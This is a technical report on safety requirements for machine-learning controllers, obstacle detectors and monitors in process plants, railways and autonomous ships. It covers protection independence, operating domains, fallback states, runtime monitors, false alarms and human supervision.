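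Testing more often helps only if tests are more frequent than demands. With monthly demands, weekly tests would reduce the accident rate to about 0.002 a year. However, a full test closes the shutdown valve and stops production, and few plants would do that every week for a controller meant to save money.

Companies therefore rely too heavily on the usual figure of one control failure in ten years. Marszal explains that they put it in a corporate standard and apply it to every loop without examining the loop. This is cautious for a conventional controller, because hardware failure statistics suggest a lower rate. But a learned controller's errors are mostly systematic. If it mishandles cold nights, a winter with 30 cold nights places 30 demands on the protection system. Clause 8.2.2 limits how low a rate engineers can assume, but the true rate can still be higher than the one they assume.

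Demands are easier to count than accidents. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 already required engineers to record the demand rate they had assumed, and Derbyshire reports that the 2016 edition puts more emphasis on collecting data about demands in service. If a controller reaches the limit once a month on average, engineers will probably find out quickly, since it has only a 5% chance of running for three months without doing so. A rate of once a year takes longer to detect, so engineers should also count how often the pressure passes an alarm limit.

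### Faults that defeat both systems

Shared sensors are the most familiar problem. Suppose the controller and the shutdown function both use transmitter PT-101, and it drifts low once in 100 years. The controller responds to the false reading by raising the pressure, and the shutdown function does not trip because it receives the same reading. This fault alone causes 0.01 accidents a year, ten times the plant's calculated total for separate systems.

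Checking for such faults is harder with a learned controller. A conventional pressure loop has one transmitter and one valve, and an engineer can see both on a drawing. A learned controller may take in dozens of readings, any of which can affect any valve it operates. The analysis under clause 11.2.10 should therefore treat every input shared with the shutdown system as a possible cause of a demand, unless tests show that the controller hardly responds to it.

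The connection between the two systems also needs checking. A learned controller may benefit from reading the shutdown system's data, but it has no reason to write to that system. If it could change a trip limit or switch on a maintenance bypass, it could remove the protection it depends on. IEC 61511 requires that communication with the control system not adversely affect any safety function, and suggests controlling which variables the control system may write to. A connection that physically allows data to travel only from the shutdown system to the controller is easier to defend than one that relies on the network behaving as expected.

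A shutdown system can be fully independent and in working order but still too slow, which is easy to miss. The 2016 edition added a definition of process safety time, which Primatech describes as the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function doesn't act. Suppose the reactor's vessel bursts at 50 bar, and its shutdown valve takes eight seconds to close after the pressure reaches 40 bar. If the pressure can rise by at most 1 bar a second, the valve closes in time. A learned controller that opens two feed valves together might make the pressure rise by 2 bar a second, and the vessel would then burst after five seconds, before the valve had closed. Engineers could prevent this with a few lines of conventional code that limit how fast the controller may move each valve.

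A simulator can introduce a similar weakness. If engineers train the controller on a model of the plant and use the same model to choose the trip limits, an error in the model affects both control and protection, and a wiring diagram would not show this shared dependence.

### Learned controllers already in service

The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials is the best-documented case. In its first test, Yokogawa's learned controller ran the column for 35 consecutive days from 17 January 2022. Managers at the plant's owner had suggested the column to Yokogawa because conventional control couldn't manage two of its valves. Operators had been setting them by hand to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

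The partners introduced the controller in three steps. They first trained it on a simulator. Operators then typed its suggestions into the control system by hand, so they could reject a bad one. Finally, after what Yokogawa describes as ensuring safety, the controller moved the valves directly. During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

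When asked, staff said they had not worried about AI controlling a real plant, because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could stop the AI and return to the normal control system. The safety instrumentation is the kind of independent layer that IEC 61511 requires. Returning to normal control is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because normal control of these two valves meant an operator working by hand.

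In this application, the controller keeps the level within about 5% of its target. Errors of that size probably spoil the product or waste steam well before they endanger anyone, so the column is a sensible place to start. Yokogawa reports no problems in the year-long field test but doesn't say how often the shutdown system acted or how close the column came to its limits. Even five years without a demand on the shutdown system would show, with 95% confidence, only that demands come less than 0.6 times a year, a limit six times the rate engineers usually assume.

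Yokogawa began selling the technology for edge controllers, small computers installed close to the equipment, in February 2023. The larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, which Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025, was deployed in a similar way. Gas Processing News describes three phases, each covering more of the gas treatment unit. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, evaluated them, and then connected them to the plant's CENTUM VP control system so that they could use the existing safety functions.

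That last detail is ambiguous. CENTUM VP is a production control system, and any protective function inside it that doesn't meet IEC 61511 can reduce risk by at most a factor of 10. A gas plant like this would normally also have a separate shutdown system, but the announcement describes only the link to the control system.

Fadhili also has several learned controllers working together, so engineers would have to add up the demands that all of them place on each shutdown function. If five controllers could each overload the same vessel once in ten years, its shutdown function would face a demand every two years on average. The total would also have to include demands that arise only from the way the controllers react to each other.

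Neither company has had to certify a neural network as a safety device. The argument for running the network without a SIL seems to have worked so far, on processes where a transmitter can measure the hazard and a valve can stop it.

### When perception is the safety function

On a driverless main-line train, the learned detector is the only source of information that someone is on the line, because there is no equivalent of a pressure transmitter or the track-bed sensors of the Nuremberg metro. If the detector misses someone, a separate braking system won't brake, however reliable it is. Several learned channels may miss fewer people, but each still has to recognise the same person from a distance.

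The offshore industry has the same difficulty. Havtil's *AI on the fast track*, an article about DNV's 2024 review, explains that a barrier can catch an AI error only if something entirely independent of the AI software detects the unsafe condition. An algorithm may not raise any alarm in a situation missing from its training data. The review describes a move towards a grey area, in which critical and complex functions have to work continuously because they have no backup. According to the review, the lack of independent detection is likely to limit where companies can safely use AI. A learned system that monitors a well for kicks is already close to that limit if drillers have no other way to detect a kick in time.

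Ships are somewhere in between. An ordinary radar can track most large vessels, and a conventional program can calculate how closely they will pass. Together they would catch many errors in a learned system that relies on cameras. They would catch fewer errors involving small wooden or plastic boats, which reflect radar poorly and are also hard to recognise in an image.

### Checking a network's answer

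Where nothing else can sense the hazard, engineers can try to check the network's answer. In certified control, the network must supply a certificate, which is evidence for its result in a form that a small conventional program can verify. This program, called the monitor, has no camera of its own. Its code is short and uses ordinary algorithms, so engineers may be able to prove it correct.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, built a prototype for three German shunting signs, which control slow movements in rail yards. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to pass. All three contain a pair of similar shapes and differ mainly in the angle of the pair, so confusing them is both easy and dangerous. The check works as follows:

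1. A neural network finds a sign in the camera image, draws a box around it and names its type.
2. The monitor receives the image, the box and the type as a certificate.
3. It cuts out the box and traces the outlines of the shapes inside.
4. It looks for two outlines that don't overlap and have similar areas and angles.
5. It compares their angle with the correct one for that type, which is 0° for Sh0, 45° for Sh1 and 90° for Wn7, and allows an error of up to 18°.
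6. If everything matches, it accepts the sign. Otherwise it rejects it.

Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs.

| Network | False detections without monitor | False detections with monitor | Signs found without monitor | Signs found with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
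| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The monitor removed all but five of about 14,000 false detections, and each check took less than a thousandth of a second. But it also rejected 10 to 15% of the signs that the networks had identified correctly.

These results are impressive for such a simple check, but they don't establish a failure rate for a railway. The researchers made the test images by altering a small number of pictures of signs and pasting them onto scenes filmed from trains, so the images aren't independent tests. The monitor was also an unverified prototype. A proof of its code would show that it applies the definition of each sign correctly, but an image can meet every condition in a definition without being that sign, as happened in at least one of the few false detections that remained.

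The monitor can't find a sign that the network missed, and even the best combination found only about half of the signs. The danger depends on what the train does when it finds no sign. A missed sign causes a delay if the train waits for permission to move, but a missed Sh0 could cause a collision if the train keeps moving until it sees a stop sign. The monitor makes a collision slightly more likely in that case by rejecting some genuine stop signs. A safer design would use the monitor to check only the signs that permit movement, and the train would obey every stop sign that the network reports, even if the monitor rejects it.

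The monitor also doesn't check which track a sign belongs to. Roßbach and Leuschel left that problem out, so a genuine Sh1 for the neighbouring track would pass.

### From signs to a clear track

The supplier CLEARSY has suggested a similar arrangement for a much more important decision, whether the track ahead is clear. Its *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes a study for the International Union of Railways in which a neural network uses images to propose that the track is clear. A separate safety controller checks the proposal against rules about the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails, whether they are parallel and how sharply they curve. CLEARSY concludes that safety relies solely on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works.

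This is a vendor's account of a proof of concept, and it gives no error rates. The conclusion doesn't follow from the geometric rules alone, because an image can pass them when the track isn't clear. The rules could catch a network that had mistaken a fence for a rail, and they might catch a large obstacle that hides part of the rails. But a child standing between two fully visible rails changes neither their spacing nor their curve. Unless the controller has some other way to rule out the child's presence, safety still depends partly on the network.

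Detecting a sign is easier to check than detecting the absence of obstacles, because the monitor can look for the features that prove the sign is there. A certificate that the track is clear would need positive evidence about the whole path, perhaps laser reflections from the track bed at short intervals all the way to the train's stopping point. Roßbach and Leuschel plan to look at obstacle detection with lidar and radar, where that kind of evidence may be available. If it is, much of the safety argument would depend on the laser measurements and the conventional program that processes them instead of on the network.

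### Commands in ordinary language

Operators can also instruct a controller through a language model by typing what they want the machine to do. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) cites a spray-coating machine whose settings a language model can already change, with no safety check between the model and the controller. The paper tests whether language models could provide that check.

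One of their examples is the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a set of beams that detects a person reaching in. The command is safe if the beams are clear, but the machine must not move if something interrupts them. A model that receives only the words can't distinguish the two cases, because the command is the same in both. If it always gives the same answer, it is right in one case out of two. Random guessing has the same expected score.

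The researchers wrote 15 such pairs for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and counted a pair only if the model answered both cases correctly. They first gave each model only the command, then added the safety rules, and finally the machine's current state.

| Model | Pairs correct: command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
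| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The isolated successes without machine state came from random variation between runs. Given only the command, Mistral 7B always allowed it and Mistral Small always refused it. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden this problem by making Mistral Small look 32 percentage points better on a larger set of 50 cases, only because most of those cases were unsafe.

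All four models are small by current standards, and larger ones would probably do better once they were given the machine's state. But a better model can't replace that information. A language filter without a signal from the light curtain can't detect that the curtain has been interrupted, just as a shutdown system without a pressure transmitter can't detect a dangerous pressure.

A conventional program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. Taukoor and colleagues point out that this isn't an independent test of safety, because the same rules had supplied the expected answers. The result still suggests a sensible division of work, in which the language model translates the operator's sentence into a proposed setting and a conventional program that reads the light curtain itself allows or rejects it.

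The study assumes that the controller and its hardware interlocks still work behind the language model, and the researchers didn't run any commands on a machine. In a real plant, every unsafe command that the model lets through becomes a demand on an interlock. If operators and automated agents send one such command a week, the interlock is in high-demand mode, and the accident rate is close to the interlock's failure rate. Checking commands before they reach the interlock therefore has some value even where the interlock is sound.

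### Verdict: kept with new evidence

"Protection shall be independent of control" is a good requirement for learned components, and it may be the most useful one in this reference for process plants. It lets a company use a controller that nobody can fully explain, because a simple, explainable system will stop the process if it becomes unsafe. The wording of IEC 61511 and the Norwegian regulations does not need to change.

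Drawings that show separate sensors, logic and valves are still necessary, but they are no longer sufficient proof. The company should replace the standard assumption of one control failure in ten years with evidence about the learned controller. It should count demands and near-demands on the shutdown system from the first day of the trial, and set in advance the number at which it will switch the controller off. It should also show that the shutdown system is fast enough for the most abrupt action the controller can take, and that no shared input or simulator has caused errors in both.

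A learned controller on a distillation column can probably meet these conditions. Condition monitoring can too, if the software only reads data from the shutdown system and staff keep testing valve XV-101 at the old interval. A ship can meet them for hazards that its radar detects reliably. No independent layer exists yet for an obstacle detector on an open railway, because nothing other than the network can establish that the track is clear. A checker like the one for shunting signs can remove some of the network's errors, but it can't establish this either.

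## Safe states and limits of operation

A shutdown system can protect a reactor because a reactor with its feed valve closed is safe. The system must meet a requirement of the form "on a detected fault, go to a safe state". Engineers call equipment fail-safe if it does this without help. On many trains, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train.

A requirement to enter a safe state after a fault works only if something detects the fault and a safe state exists. A learned component makes detection harder because it can be wrong while all the hardware is working correctly. The lack of a safe state is a problem that predates machine learning. A ship in a busy strait or a half-finished drilling operation can't simply stop, whatever kind of software controls it.

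### Errors without a hardware fault

A pressure transmitter typically sends its reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The lowest pressure gives 4 milliamps, so a current of zero means a broken wire or a failed transmitter, and the shutdown logic can close the valve. An obstacle detector has no equivalent signal for its mistakes, because it reports "no objects" both when the track is clear and when it has missed something.

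*RailVQA* (2026), a paper on image understanding for automatic trains, describes a case in which a bicycle lies across the left rail but the detector reports no objects in any of 20 frames. The researchers' software then marks the detector as unreliable and passes the images to a larger model, which finds the bicycle. The software appears to do this because the detector found no people or cars. That is a reasonable cue for a second look, but most clear track also has no people or cars, so a train that braked on this cue would be stopped most of the time.

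The safe state has to trigger on conditions and inputs unlike those in the component's tests, as well as on hardware faults. Someone has to write down the component's limits before anyone can detect that it is operating outside them.

### Writing down the operating domain

DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), also called DIN DKE SPEC 99004, is the main guide for railways. It covers fully automated rail vehicles and draws on other fields, such as the car industry. A specification of this type requires less consensus than a full standard.

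DIN covers the operating domain throughout the system's life, from the operational concept and risk analysis to monitoring in service. During design, engineers choose the domain's attributes, balance the training data across them, and plan how to test and monitor the limits. The vocabulary has three main groups: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Obstacle detection is one of three example uses.

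A supplier might apply the three groups to a driverless train as follows. The limits are invented for illustration.

| Group | Possible limit | How the train could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Listed sections of line, with no level crossings | Position on a digital map |
| Environmental conditions | Visibility of at least 300 m | Visibility sensor |
| Environmental conditions | No snow on the track | Weather service and reports from staff |
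| Dynamic elements | Train speed of at most 40 km/h | Speedometer |

Test results should determine the limits. *SynRailObs* (2025) tested four obstacle detectors at different distances, using average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Scores were 69 to 74% within 15 metres but 42 to 48% at 60 to 75 metres, where an obstacle could be less than 20 pixels across. The researchers consider detection reliable up to 45 metres, which is generous, since scores had already fallen to 62 to 65% at 30 to 45 metres. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can stop within 45 metres from about 34 km/h, so these detectors would not support the 40 km/h limit in the table.

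### Checking the limits directly

The simplest way to detect a departure from a model's domain is to measure each condition and compare it with its limit. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a factory model that checks photographs for welding defects. Its domain includes limits on image brightness, rotation (at most 30 degrees either way) and shift (at most 5 millimetres). A conventional program can check all of these, and engineers can trace and test that program as they would an interlocking rule.

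Direct checks cover only conditions that somebody listed and a sensor can measure. The bicycle on the rail might break none of the limits in the table. The checks also have to be independent of the component they guard. For example, a ship might be allowed to use its learned vessel detector only when five or fewer vessels are nearby. The count should come from radar rather than the detector, because any vessel the detector misses would go uncounted, and the ship could appear to be within its limits when it isn't.

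### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Statistical monitors check for inputs that differ from the training data, without needing a list of conditions written in advance. One common method stores a numerical summary of each training image. It then measures the distance between a new image's summary and the fifth-closest stored summary, and flags the image as unfamiliar if that distance is above a limit. Another method trains a network to compress and rebuild normal data, and flags any input that the network rebuilds badly.

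In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitors that check operating conditions, detect unfamiliar inputs or predict the model's failure. They study runway detection during landing, but the distinction applies equally to trains. A model may handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones, so they treat unfamiliarity as a rough proxy for error at best.

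Trees can cause false alarms. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that two earlier methods labelled tree trunks as unfamiliar objects in road lidar recordings of forest scenes. The paper's own method avoided these errors and still detected fallen branches and packages. A train using one of the earlier methods might stop repeatedly on a line through woodland.

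Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that directly predicts when a person detector will miss someone. They trained it on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. The monitor compares the detector's internal data with a general-purpose vision model's description of the same image, and rejects the image if the two don't match. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs raised the share only to about 65%.

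This is strong evidence for predicting failure instead of measuring unfamiliarity, at least on everyday photographs. But in images of rain, snow and fog, the new monitor's result was 71.4%, only about three percentage points better than the best of the three standard monitors. Even in the everyday photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector missed more than 15% of the people.

Two maritime tests measured detection rates more directly. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) used a minute of motion data from simulated vessels to predict the next minute, then checked whether the predicted motion was normal. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) ran a small test of a camera monitor using synthetic hazards.

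| Test | What the monitor had to detect | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaku and colleagues | Abnormal motion of the vessel | 5% | About 1% of normal states, in the best cases |
| Christensen and colleagues | Unusual hazards in harbour images | None | About 4% |

Neither the motion monitor result nor the camera test shows how well a ship's systems would detect that its vessel detector had become unreliable. The motion monitor could detect a rudder problem or a sudden current, but not a missed fishing boat, which doesn't change how the ship moves. The camera test was too small, and its hazards too artificial, to support a claim that the miss rate is near zero. Rail engineers have even less evidence, since the safe.trAIn partners lacked a reliable way to detect inputs outside the operating domain.

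Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest a different trigger, based on how easily the model changes its answer. For some networks, engineers can calculate a number *c* for an input *x* such that

‖δ‖ < c implies f(x) = f(x + δ)

Here *f* is the model's output and δ is any change to the input. If *c* is small, a slight disturbance could change the answer, so the system can switch to a fallback in these borderline cases. But a large *c* means only that the answer is stable, and a detector can still be wrong about the bicycle.

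### When stopping isn't safe

A train is the easiest moving system to bring to a safe state, because it can brake and stay where it is. But the best place to stop depends on the situation. A train beside a fire should keep moving, and a train in a tunnel may be safer if it continues slowly to the exit.

Leaving the safe state can be dangerous too. Suppose a train hits someone, its perception system fails and it stops. If it waits for the system to recover, as in the European parking trials, the camera might show a clear track ahead while the person is under the train. The sensors in most projects can't reliably detect such an impact, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Impact and Overrun Detection in Automated Rail Transport* (2025), so a driverless train needs a separate impact detector to restart safely without human help.

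In drilling, stopping the pumps can increase the danger. The weight of the drilling fluid holds back the fluids in the rock, and pumping it around the well adds some pressure. If a learned controller switches off the pumps because of a doubtful reading, the pressure at the bottom falls, and gas or oil may flow in. Closing the valves at the top contains the flow, but the pressure underneath can then rise enough to fracture the rock. The right response is a sequence of steps that depends on the depth, the fluid and what the crew was doing.

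If a learned controller on a process unit fails, the plant can usually switch to a conventional controller and keep the shutdown system in case that fails too. The fallback for condition monitoring is simpler. If the readings from valve XV-101 no longer resemble the training data, the software marks the valve as unmonitored, and staff return to the old test interval.

### The envelope and fallback states in the MASS Code

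The IMO's voluntary MASS Code has the most developed rules for a vehicle that can't always stop. Under the Code, each autonomous function has its own operating domain, and the ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do and under what limits. The envelope covers factors such as the area of operation, weather, traffic and the division of work between people and machines. It must also include reasonably foreseeable malfunctions.

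As conditions get worse, the ship passes through up to four stages:

1. Normal operation: the ship is within its envelope.
2. Degraded state: a function has left its operating domain, but the ship as a whole can continue within its envelope.
3. Fallback state: the ship can't stay within its envelope, so it enters a condition that its designers defined in advance.
4. Contingency plan: the ship has gone beyond its fallback states, and the crew or operators follow an emergency plan.

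Each function should be able to detect whether it is within its domain. The ship should alert its operators when a critical system is about to leave its domain, when the ship enters a fallback state and when it needs to enter one but can't. A fallback state must not create an intolerable risk, and the response has to avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. If the risk assessment requires it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The ship's certificate record lists the conditions for entering each fallback state and what the ship then does.

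These rules suit learned components well, because a ship can leave its envelope without any equipment failing. Their weakness is the lack of numbers. IMO doesn't state how reliably or quickly a function must detect that it has left its domain. Its example of a traffic limit is "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", and the applicant has to supply the X. In the DNV article *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis expects operational limits and fallback arrangements to become central to each approval, but lists fallback among the open questions.

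### A ship loses reliable perception in traffic

Suppose a cargo ship is travelling through a busy strait at 12 knots, or about 6 metres a second. A learned component detects other vessels in camera images, and a conventional radar tracks the larger ones. The learned component needs two nautical miles of visibility. The ship's operational envelope allows it to continue on radar alone if at most five vessels are within six miles.

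Fog reduces visibility to one mile. A sensor detects this after 30 seconds, by which time the ship has travelled about 190 metres. The camera function is now outside its domain, so the ship is in a degraded state and alerts the remote operator. The radar then detects eight vessels within six miles, which means the ship has also left its envelope and must enter a fallback state.

If the fallback is to stop, and the ship slows at a steady rate over five minutes, it travels another 930 metres before it stops. It is then in a traffic lane in fog, where a 2-knot current carries it about 60 metres a minute. Other ships have to avoid it, and the fishing boats that its radar may have missed are still a collision risk.

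A better fallback might be to slow to 5 knots, stay in the lane, sound fog signals and steer by radar towards a waiting area chosen before the voyage. The ship could anchor there, since IMO requires the anchor to work by automatic or remote control during a fallback. If the radar fails on the way, the contingency plan might be to warn nearby ships and the local traffic service, and to anchor at once if the water is shallow enough.

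The ship has to remain safe without help until a person takes control. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments in which this could take more than 20 seconds on a highly automated inland vessel, and survey results that suggest it could take minutes on merchant ships. At 12 knots, a ship would cover 1.1 kilometres in three minutes.

One experiment shows that a universal fallback would work poorly. At least 11 people judged possible manoeuvres in each of 40 harbour scenes containing a fire, a diver's flag, a person in the water or a warning sign. Most raters accepted holding position in only 45% of the scenes and turning to starboard in 50%. A vision-language model (GPT-5) chose an acceptable manoeuvre in 68% of the scenes, but typically took 16 seconds.

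With only 40 scenes, the difference between 45 and 68% is uncertain, and newer models may well do better. The low score for holding position is more useful to a regulator. It comes from a small vessel that can hold position in a harbour, which would be much harder for a large cargo ship in a current.

### The cost of false alarms

Stopping can cause harm, so engineers can't set every monitor to trigger at the slightest doubt. For road vehicles, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts a monitor as good if it increases safety without making the system less available. Monitors with false-alarm rates that look low in a paper can fail this test badly. A monitor that checks a train once a second for 20 hours a day makes 72,000 checks. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 720 false alarms a day, and even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about seven.

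Engineers could make the train respond only after three alarms in a row. This would filter out isolated errors, but false alarms often come in groups. Isaku and colleagues, for example, found more of them during sharp turns. The train also keeps moving while it waits, and at 120 km/h it travels 100 metres in three seconds.

An unnecessary stop may protect the people in front of a train but endanger others. The train may block a level crossing that an ambulance needs. Passengers may lose patience, open a door and walk along the next track. Trains behind it also have to stop, and staff may then direct traffic by procedures they rarely use. If a train stops unnecessarily once in every 20 hours of running, and one in 100,000 of those stops leads to a death in one of these ways, the rate is 5×10⁻⁷ deaths an hour, five times the target of 10⁻⁷ for the obstacle detector itself.

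Frequent false alarms also give staff a reason to switch the monitor off. If the train leaves its operating domain once every 1,000 hours but stops unnecessarily once every 20 hours, staff see 50 false alarms for each real one. Zimmermann and colleagues call this problem, alarm fatigue, a key challenge for such monitors. A monitor that catches 99% of real departures but is switched off a fifth of the time catches only 79% of them. One that catches 90% and stays on is safer, although it scores lower in a laboratory test.

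### What the requirement should contain

The rewritten requirement should start by stating the operating domain and how the system checks each limit. If no sensor can check a limit, the supplier should say who checks it and how often.

The requirements should also set a minimum detection rate for the monitor, which engineers can derive from the risk. Suppose a train leaves its operating domain once in 100 hours, and each undetected departure has a one in 10,000 chance of ending with the train hitting someone. Without a monitor, that is 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. If the railway allows 10⁻⁷ from this cause, the monitor has to catch at least nine in ten departures, assuming the fallback then works. Detecting about 30 varied departures without a miss would support that rate with 95% confidence, and a test of that size is realistic. The monitor doesn't reduce the errors that the detector makes inside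 its domain, so those need their own share of the allowed accident rate.

The time limit follows from how far the system travels before it is safe. For a train at speed *v* that brakes at rate *a* and can reliably detect obstacles up to a distance *R*, the time *t* available for detecting the problem and applying the brakes is

t ≤ (R − v² / 2a) / v

If fog suddenly cuts *R* to 80 metres while the train is travelling at 40 km/h and can brake at 1 m/s², *t* is about 1.6 seconds. Waiting for three alarms at one-second intervals would take too long.

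Each situation also needs its own fallback, tested in the conditions where the system would use it. For the running cases, the list might begin like this:

| Situation | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Train in fog on an open line | Slow until it can stop within the distance it can check |
| Train with failed perception in a tunnel | Continue slowly to the exit if the control centre confirms that the line is clear; otherwise stop |
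| Ship on the open sea | Slow down and keep clear of other vessels by radar |
| Ship in a busy strait | Slow down, stay in the lane and steer by radar to a waiting area |
| Learned controller with unfamiliar readings | Switch to conventional control; shut down if the process reaches a limit |
| Condition monitor with unfamiliar readings | Mark the valve as unmonitored and restore the old test interval |

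The requirement should also limit false alarms, because a supplier could otherwise meet the detection rate with a monitor that raises so many that staff would switch it off. The operator should record every activation of the monitor and every period in which staff bypass it.

### Verdict: rewritten

A learned component could meet the requirement "on a detected fault, go to a safe state" and still be dangerous, because it can miss a person without any fault for the system to detect. More evidence wouldn't solve this, so for learned components the trigger has to change from a fault to a departure from the operating domain or a sign that the model is failing. The original wording still works for hardware and should remain there.

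Ship rules are closest to the rewritten requirement, and the mandatory version of the MASS Code could complete it by requiring each applicant to state a detection rate and a time limit. Rail has a vocabulary for the domain in DIN DKE SPEC 99004, but a driverless train would still lack a proven monitor for unfamiliar obstacles in good weather. A learned process controller could meet the requirement now if the plant keeps a working conventional controller to switch to. A condition monitor could meet it by doing little more than showing "unknown" on the maintenance screen when it cannot assess the equipment.

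## Human supervision of control and monitoring

A person is often the fallback when a learned component reaches its limits. Many designs also rely on a person in normal operation, under a requirement of the form "a competent person supervises and can intervene". A function that meets this requirement is often not assigned a SIL, because the person is supposed to make the safety decision. Markussen and colleagues point out that a supplier in the petroleum industry that doesn't have to demonstrate a SIL is fairly free to choose the hardware, operating system and development method. The supervisor then has to catch errors that the engineering required for a SIL would have prevented.

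### Approving, watching and acting on advice

"Supervision" can mean any of three jobs:

- Approving each action: the software proposes a change of course, and the ship turns only if an officer accepts it.
- Watching and overriding: a learned controller moves the valves by itself, and an operator steps in if something looks wrong.
- Acting on advice: a condition monitor reports that valve XV-101 is slowing down, and maintenance staff decide what to do.

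The effect of human inaction depends on what the machine learning system does. A ship stays on its course if the officer ignores a proposed turn, whereas a controller keeps running if the operator ignores it. If a monitor gives no warning, the valve stays in service without anyone having decided to keep it there.

The operators' job can change during a project without much notice. At ENEOS, operators first approved the learned controller's suggestions and later monitored the controller as it moved the valves itself.

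Human supervision also depends on the operator having enough time to respond. The reactor in the earlier example normally runs at up to 32 bar and trips at 40. If the pressure rises from 32 bar at 1 bar a second, the operator has eight seconds to notice, work out the cause and act before the reactor trips. That is too short to rely on, which is why the plant has a shutdown system. On a slow distillation column, the operator might have half an hour.

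### Why advice usually escapes a SIL

The argument for leaving advisory software without a SIL is that it can't move a valve or apply a brake. A trained person reads each result, compares it with other information and may reject it. A wrong result does harm only if that person also makes a mistake, and that person made the same decisions before the software was introduced.

EPSF, the French rail authority, similarly separates machine learning models that take part directly in a safety action from those that inform someone who makes the decision. A model that reads trackside signals for a driverless train belongs to the first group, even if a conventional program applies the brakes, because nobody systematically checks its readings. The second group includes models that look for cracks in rails and suggest maintenance.

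EPSF expects much more of a model that acts than of one that informs. For a model that acts, the company has to establish a maximum probability for each wrong output that could create a hazard. For a model that informs, the company states the conditions in which the model should be used and an expected accuracy, which it does not have to guarantee. The person who receives the results needs training in the model's limits, another way to check a result, and reminders that the model can be wrong.

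Having a person check each alarm works well for false alarms. If the model reports a crack in a sound rail, a track worker tests the rail with an ultrasonic probe and finds no crack, and the railway loses a few hours. The check does not catch cracks that the model misses, because track workers only inspect places where the model has reported one.

EPSF assumes that a person can't critically judge a false negative, a warning that should have come but didn't. Training, explanations and checking tools help people judge results they have received, but they don't prompt anyone to inspect track that the model has passed as sound. For missed cracks, the model is therefore closer to one that acts, because no person is there to catch its error before the rail breaks. EPSF would do better to distinguish between kinds of error than between kinds of model.

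The advisory argument still holds despite this objection if the railway goes on inspecting its track exactly as before, because a crack that the model misses is then no more dangerous than it was without the model.

### When the railway inspects less often

Suppose ten cracks a year start on a line, and each takes 12 months to grow from a detectable size to a broken rail. An ultrasonic inspection finds 90% of the cracks present. With an inspection every six months, there are two chances to find each crack, and 1% of cracks are missed both times if the misses are independent. The line then averages one broken rail every ten years.

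The railway then fits its passenger trains with cameras and a machine learning model that finds 95% of cracks before the rail breaks. A maintenance planner reviews every warning. After two good years, the railway decides to save money on ultrasonic inspections.

| Arrangement | Cracks that inspections miss | Cracks that the model misses | Broken rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection every 6 months, no model | 1% | no model | One in 10 years |
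| Inspection every 6 months, with model | 1% | 5% | One in 200 years |
| Inspection every 12 months, with model | 10% | 5% | One in 20 years |
| Inspection every 24 months, with model | 55% | 5% | One in about 4 years |

With inspections 24 months apart, half the cracks start and break between two inspections, and the inspection misses a tenth of the rest, so 55% go undetected by inspection. The calculation also assumes that the model and the inspections miss cracks independently. A camera can't see a crack inside the rail, so most of the cracks it missed in practice would be internal.

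If *N* cracks start each year, the model misses a share *m* of them, and inspections at interval *T* miss a share *q(T)*, then

broken rails per year = N · m · q(T)

The line stays as safe as it was before the model only if

m ≤ q(old interval) / q(new interval)

For a 12-month interval, the model may miss at most 10% of cracks (0.01 / 0.10). For a 24-month interval, the limit is 1.8% (0.01 / 0.55).

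A safety function that may fail in at most 1.8% of demands has a PFD target of 0.018, which is in the SIL 1 band. The railway is therefore relying on the model as it would on a SIL 1 function, although the model still only gives advice and the planner reviews every warning. Even at 12 months, the railway is claiming a tenfold risk reduction, the most that IEC 61511 allows for a function in an ordinary control system.

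The model may also do worse in service than in its trial, perhaps because the trial took place in a dry summer. If it misses 20% of cracks and the railway inspects every 12 months, a rail would break every five years, twice as often as before the railway bought the model. At 24 months, inspections would find fewer than half of the cracks that the model missed, and the railway would learn about the others when the rails broke.

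The same applies to valve XV-101. If the reactor shutdown has a PFD of 0.005 with yearly tests, testing every two years roughly doubles it to 0.01, the upper limit of SIL 2, unless the monitor finds the failures between tests.

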